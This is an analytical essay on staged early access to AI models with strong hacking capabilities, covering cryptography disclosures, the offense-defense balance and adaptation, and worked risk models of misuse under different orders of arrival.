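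On 30 October Lambert returned to the claim and largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous. Lambert conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability instead of a catastrophe. Lambert was still somewhat optimistic, partly because a flaw alone does no damage. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular web page.

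Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions haven't come true. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had been fixing flaws for five months when it arrived. The calm that followed is what one would expect either if Mythos-level hacking was never very dangerous or if the head start had worked. The PHP flaws give some reason to worry about the April scenario, because they were still open then and PHP's developers were not yet treating them as urgent.

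### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their separate tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep online communication secure. The flaws are mathematical, so no software update can repair the affected methods. Users have to replace them with *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies say the new findings don't affect the US standards for it.

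The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had already called for a faster switch before the joint statement.

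Switching to post-quantum cryptography takes much longer than installing a patch. Every device, program and service that uses the old methods has to change, and two systems can only communicate securely if both support the new ones. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems, and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027, and earlier for their most critical systems. Few hospitals or small firms could switch that quickly.

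Some of the damage may also be impossible to prevent. The NSA, America's electronic spying agency, says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they learned to break the encryption. The agency also warns that some equipment on sale today may never be able to run the new encryption methods (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It wants operators to build systems that can switch methods easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This would make the next such discovery less disruptive.

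Telling the government first was reasonable, because the government sets standards and can warn other countries privately. But the NSA both protects and intercepts communications, and a weakness in encryption is useful for both jobs. The United States may therefore have gained an exclusive head start in spying while everyone else prepares. Two companies also made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a capable foreign developer could make one before most of the world has switched to stronger encryption.

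### Adapting to capabilities that spread

Staged access combines two approaches distinguished in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). *Capability-modifying* measures affect which AI systems exist and who can use them. *Adaptation* reduces the harm from a capability, taking its spread as given. The distinction is similar to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

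Bernardi and colleagues expect the first approach to weaken as training gets cheaper, because a rule that covers every developer of a given capability must cover more organisations each year, including smaller ones. Restrictions also block good uses. For instance, a filter on virology questions hinders medical students.

They divide adaptation into three kinds according to when it acts. Suppose a gang wants to use AI to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom:

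- *Avoidance* makes the gang less likely to try, for example through agreements that let police arrest its members abroad.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by patching the hospital's software.
- *Remedy* limits the harm if the attack succeeds, for example with backup systems and paper records.

Project Glasswing worked almost entirely on defence, and little on remedies that limit the harm after an attack. This gap matters because remedies help even when defenders haven't found the right flaw first. For example, a hospital that can restore its records within hours is better off whichever program the attackers broke into.

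Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recommends building up defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that nuclear nonproliferation depends on materials that are hard to produce and fairly easy to track. AI has no close equivalent once training becomes cheap, so keeping a capability scarce would take increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing.

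The argument is strong against permanent restriction, at least for hacking. It is weaker against temporary restriction, because a developer that published its best model immediately would leave defenders no buffer. Barnett and Scher would also object that some capabilities are too dangerous to adapt to, and that for these the buffer only delays a disaster.

### How attack and defence scale

Whether adaptation can work depends partly on which side benefits when attackers and defenders both get better tools. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's models (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, an army too small to cover its border leaves gaps for an invader, but if both armies grow large enough, the defender can cover the whole border. Software can follow the same pattern because a program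 has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves few for attackers to find.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. Defenders fix a share *r* of those they find. The attacker can then use:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p × r)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
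|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better tools eventually make a program much safer if defenders fix every flaw they find, but they keep helping the attacker if defenders fix only half. A head start also helps less when defenders fix only half. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find 50% of them, and staged access raises the defenders' share to 90%. The number of flaws attackers can use falls from 25 to 5 if defenders fix all they find, but only from 37.5 to 27.5 if they fix half. On these invented numbers, money for maintainers may do more good than a better model for finding bugs.

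Two sides with the same model would find many of the same flaws, which favours whoever starts first. It is also uncertain whether the supply of flaws is limited. In Stamos's optimistic scenario, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws, and defenders could eventually find them all. In his pessimistic scenario, each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. Curl's experience fits the first scenario, but PHP seems far from running out of flaws, with seven more critical ones a month after the emergency.

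### Why biology may favour attackers more

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines overnight, but biology has no equivalent. The fastest COVID-19 vaccine programmes took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Britain. Health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people one at a time, whereas a contagious virus spreads on its own.

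Defenders against dangerous viruses would also struggle to use a head start the way Glasswing's partners did. Software defenders can safely attack their own systems to see what breaks, but nobody can test dangerous viruses on people. Designing possible viruses to prepare for them might also create recipes for dangerous ones. And there are too many possible diseases to prepare a separate vaccine for each.

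These disadvantages apply only once someone has made and released a dangerous virus, which is far harder than downloading a hacking tool. A head start would therefore be most useful for measures that work against many diseases or stop an attacker early. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, and better ventilation and protective masks work against most airborne viruses. Such measures take years to put in place, so a few months of early access would mostly help with planning and vaccine design, and governments can start on the rest without a frontier model.

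### Who gets left out, who chooses, and who leaks

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". All 11 named partners are based in the United States. Schools, hospitals and foreign governments benefited when their suppliers fixed shared software, but they couldn't use the model on systems they built themselves. Many of them need simpler help first. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems and recommended basics such as regular updates and good access controls.

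Anthropic, a private company, also decided which organisations would be protected first. Two of its partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access could help them against competitors that Anthropic didn't choose. Two others, Amazon and Google, supply Anthropic's computing. There were good reasons to include all four, since a huge number of organisations rely on their systems, but outsiders had no way to appeal. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Published criteria and a right of appeal would be useful even before such a body exists.

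Platformer quoted a further worry from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that a single private company now held ways to attack almost every well-known software project. In her view, this made the company's model weights and its list of unfixed flaws more attractive to steal. Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Including more defenders makes leaks more likely. If each member of a group independently has a 2% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 12 members and 64% with 50. Leaks can be accidental. In the PHP case, Calif published its video by mistake, and Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos two weeks before the launch through a misconfigured website.

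A leaked flaw endangers one program until its users update, while leaked weights would let attackers find many more flaws. A developer can therefore prevent the worst leaks by partners by not giving them the weights, as Anthropic did. It can also tell each partner only about flaws in that partner's own software. That rule doesn't work for software as widely shared as PHP, because suppliers need the fix early so their customers can install it on the day the flaw becomes public.

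## A worked estimate of misuse risk under different orders of arrival

Arguments about who should get dangerous AI capabilities first often depend on unstated quantities, such as how long defenders need or how likely the first holder is to abuse its position. Putting numbers on these quantities shows which ones decide the answer. All inputs to the model below are invented, so its results are useful only for comparing orders of arrival.

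### How many actors have the capability

The earlier calculation of attacks by several holders also included the chance of success and the number of years. Without them, the formula for N holders who each have a chance p of misusing a capability is:

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance is 9.6% with 10 holders and 63.4% with 100.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many people could end it. Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists with at least five papers on dangerous genetic techniques, as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit one. For the civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a century, each of them could have no more than about a one in 26 million chance of misuse per year. With that many holders, tiny differences in p decide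 the result, and nobody can measure p that finely.

The formula also assumes that holders act independently. The table keeps the average chance at 1% but varies how the holders' actions are related.

| | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder has a 1% chance | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One holder in ten has a 10% chance, and the rest have none | 10.0% | 65.1% |
| There is a 10% chance that every holder has a 10% chance, and otherwise none has any | 6.5% | 10.0% |

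When the holders differ from one another, as in the middle row, spread in p around its average makes survival less likely. Sotos expects this of any spread, but survival becomes more likely when the spread comes from something that affects all the holders together, as in the bottom row, such as a war or a new jailbreak that works on a model they all use. With 100 linked holders, misuse is much less likely to happen at all, but when it does, about ten cases happen at once. Hospitals and police might cope with one attack a year for ten years but not with ten attacks in a month.

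### When well-meaning actors disagree

The number of holders matters even if none of them is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants the best for the world and any one member can take an irreversible step alone. Publishing a model's weights is such a step. Each developer estimates, with some random error, whether publication would do more good than harm.

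If publication would do net harm equal to the typical error in a developer's estimate, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five. It rises because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include a more optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

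"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept a vote. On the same assumptions, a majority vote among five developers would approve the harmful publication only 3% of the time. Real developers read much of the same research and share some biases, so their errors overlap. This weakens the curse but also makes a vote less reliable.

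Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. The objection seems stronger for exposing wrongdoing than for publishing weights, since a developer who withholds weights can still publish them later.

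### Adding a head start

The order of arrival enters the model through time. Let L be the defenders' head start, in years, and D the time they need to put defences in place. L is negative if attackers got the capability first. Attackers then face undefended targets for:

years of exposure = max(0, D − L)

This means D − L, or zero if the head start is longer than the defenders need. The invented inputs are:

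- Defenders need one year (D = 1).
- Attackers as a group misuse the capability at a rate of 5% a year before defences are ready and 1% a year afterwards. Fifty attackers at 0.1% each would produce the 5%.
- While L is positive, one actor has an exclusive lead and abuses it at a rate of 2% a year. This rate stands for the coups and domestic repression that a leader might attempt.
- The estimate covers the exclusive lead and the three years after attackers get the capability.

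To combine the rates, multiply each one by the time it applies, add the results, and convert the sum into a probability:

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − exp(−sum of rate × time)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the formula adapts the at-least-one formula to continuous time. With a six-month head start, the sum is 5% × 0.5 for the exposed period, plus 1% × 2.5 for the defended period, plus 2% × 0.5 for the holder, which makes 6%. The formula converts this to a risk of 5.8%.

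| Head start (L) | Years of exposure | Risk if the holder's rate is 2% | Risk if the holder's rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 years | 1.5 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 years | 0.5 | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 year | 0 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 2 years | 0 | 6.8% | 12.2% |

If the holder's rate is 2%, a longer head start reduces the risk until the lead reaches one year, when the defences are ready. Any further lead only gives the holder more time to misuse the capability, and a two-year lead is no better than none. A five-month lead, close to what testers have measured for hacking, gives a risk of 6.0%. If the holder's rate is 5%, even the first months of lead raise the risk. The break-even rate is 4%, because each year of head start moves attackers from a 5% rate to a 1% rate, a reduction of four percentage points.

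These figures make short leads look slightly too safe compared with long ones, because the three years start when attackers get access. A two-year lead therefore includes five years in which something can go wrong, compared with three years if there is no lead. The alternative is to count three years from the day anyone first has the capability.

| Head start (L) | Holder's rate 2%, fixed calendar | Holder's rate 5%, fixed calendar |
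|---|---|---|
| −0.5 years | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 0 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 years | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| 1 year | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 2 years | 4.9% | 10.4% |

Counting attacks over a fixed calendar period makes a lead look better and raises the break-even rate to 5%, because each month of delay also removes a month of possible attacks from the count. A fixed period suits a government that wants to know its risk over the next three years, but it can make attacks that were only postponed look as if they were prevented. With a three-year lead, the estimate would include no attacks even if attackers got the capability the day after the period ended.

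### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 5.8% case (a six-month lead and a holder's rate of 2%, counted from the attackers' access) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Risk if halved | Risk if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' time (D), 1 year | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Attackers' rate before defences, 5% | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Attackers' rate after defences, 1% | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Holder's rate, 2% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
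| Head start (L), 0.5 years | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The time defenders take to install fixes has the largest effect, and the head start has one of the smallest. In this estimate, installing fixes in six months instead of twelve would reduce the risk more than doubling the head start. The table leaves out the number of attackers, which could change by much more than a factor of two. If open weights produced ten times as many attackers, both of their rates would rise tenfold and the risk would go from 5.8% to 40%.

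The defenders' time also matters in a more detailed model, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a contest where each side can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, and users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch. How well the defender wrote and tested patches affected the results most.

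When the attacker and the defender always had the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and left the defender hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone for 24 weeks made attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone, and Landolt and colleagues calculate that 24 weeks was the best length. That figure is less reliable than the general result because it depends on a penalty for delay that they chose from the range where the best length is neither zero nor the maximum, and it falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. They also assume that the developer controls when attackers catch up and that nobody abuses the exclusive access.

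### What happens when the dates are uncertain

So far the model has treated L and D as known. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes both of them random and calculates the chance that chosen defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before a planned public release:

chance of finishing first = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the planned lead in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year lead has an 11% chance of success. Extending the lead indefinitely would barely raise that chance, because attackers would usually find a substitute long before the defenders finished.

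The same kind of uncertainty removes nearly all the benefit of a lead in the invented example. With L and D both fixed at one year, exposure was zero and the risk was 4.9%. If each instead varies independently around an average of one year, in the way Commey assumes, defenders finish first only half the time and the risk is 6.6%. With no head start and the same uncertainty about D, the risk is 6.5%, so the holder's abuse cancels out what the defenders gain from the lead. Commey's assumption makes very short and very long waits fairly common, so a well-run defence programme would probably do better. Still, a lead should be comfortably longer than the defenders expect to need.

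Commey also points out that withholding a model delays defenders outside the chosen group. In the illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43. L could therefore be negative for a small hospital outside the scheme while a large software company has a head start. An analyst should estimate L separately for each important group of defenders.

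### How such estimates mislead

The rates are the weakest inputs. Even in research on dangerous viruses, where accidents leave records, estimates differ enormously. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory staff in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year per laboratory. For ten laboratories over ten years, the at-least-one formula gives an 18% chance of an escape. Because four infections is a small sample, a standard calculation puts the plausible range for that chance at roughly 5% to 39%.

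Klotz and Sylvester's worst case of 91% uses a yearly rate of 2.4%, which they derived from an official estimate of a 70% chance of escape over 50 years at a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. The government later cut that estimate to 0.11%, but expert reviewers criticised the new figure for its optimistic assumptions about human error and its incorrect treatment of events that depend on one another.

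*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, describes an even wider disagreement. One pair of researchers put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. A virologist who did such experiments used the same data but allowed for special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

There are even fewer cases of deliberate misuse to count, so analysts often ask experts to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 specialists was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. This forecast and Righetti's estimate for GovAI are both more careful than choosing 5% arbitrarily, but neither is a measurement.

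The model also gives every misuse equal weight. In the first table, a one-year lead cuts the attackers' total from 7% to 3% and adds 2% for the holder. If abuse by the holder would do more than twice the harm of an average attack, the lead increases expected harm even though it makes misuse less likely. A permanent dictatorship would easily pass that threshold, but an executive using the system to spy on a competitor would not.

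Averages are a poor guide to the harm from attacks too. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. In one model that fits the data, an attack ten times as deadly is only about 25 times rarer, so a few huge attacks account for much of the harm. They estimate that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 in that period was between 11% and 35%. They report each model's estimate separately because an average could hide the uncertainty about the largest attacks. Someone estimating AI misuse has far fewer cases to work from, so they have even more reason to give several estimates.

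Capabilities also keep advancing. Suppose a new one appears every six months, the first holder has each to itself for six months, and defenders need a year from its appearance to protect against it. Attackers then get each new capability just as defenders finish dealing with the previous one, so exposure never ends, and the first holder always has an exclusive lead. The risk over the same period rises from 5.8% to about 20%. Because AI research is speeding up, this scenario may be more realistic for hacking, unless defenders can build protections that work against several generations at once.

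Finally, the whole model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full estimate is:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

For instance, if there is a 20% chance that the model omits something decisive, and the true risk would then be 30%, the estimate rises from 5.8% to about 11%. Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with tiny probabilities, which even a small chance of error can outweigh. The correction also matters for a moderate estimate when the chance of error is as large as it is here.

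They advise checking the theory, the model and the arithmetic separately, and cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Published figures can also be hard to reproduce for harmless reasons such as rounding. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a 15.8% chance of an escape from 14 laboratories over five years, at a yearly rate of 0.003 per laboratory. With these inputs, the formula gives 19%. The rate was probably rounded up from about 0.0025.

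### Better practice, and what should change the inputs

Murray and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their work on cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk without AI, ask experts for a range for each input, and then draw thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges to get a range for the result. They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they disagree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise subtracts the existing risk from the risk after a model's release, so that a developer is responsible only for the added risk. Differences are usually more reliable than totals, because an error that affects both estimates partly cancels out.

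An estimate that uses ranges can still be unreliable if the analyst chooses them badly. When Commey tested four release policies over 2,048 combinations of inputs, keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should explain where the ranges came from and list the evidence that would change them.

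| Input | Evidence that should raise it | Evidence that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Published or leaked weights, cheaper hardware | Arrests, hosting companies that turn attackers away |
| Attackers' rate before defences | More attempts in developers' logs, more foiled plots | A usable capability that has been public for months with few attempts |
| Attackers' rate after defences | Successful attacks on fully updated systems | Skilled testers who repeatedly fail to get in |
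| Head start (L) | Tests in which open-weight models fall further behind | Stolen weights, signs that attackers had the capability earlier |
| Defenders' time (D) | A growing backlog of unfixed flaws, slow installation | Most users installing fixes within weeks |
| Holder's rate of abuse | Leaders with unmonitored access, dismissed auditors | Independent auditors who can read the logs and find no abuse |

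Evidence on attempts and near misses is especially valuable, because the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an analyst thinks the annual rate of misuse is equally likely to be 5% or 1%, a year without any misuse lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%. A year with at least one case raises it from 50% to 83%.
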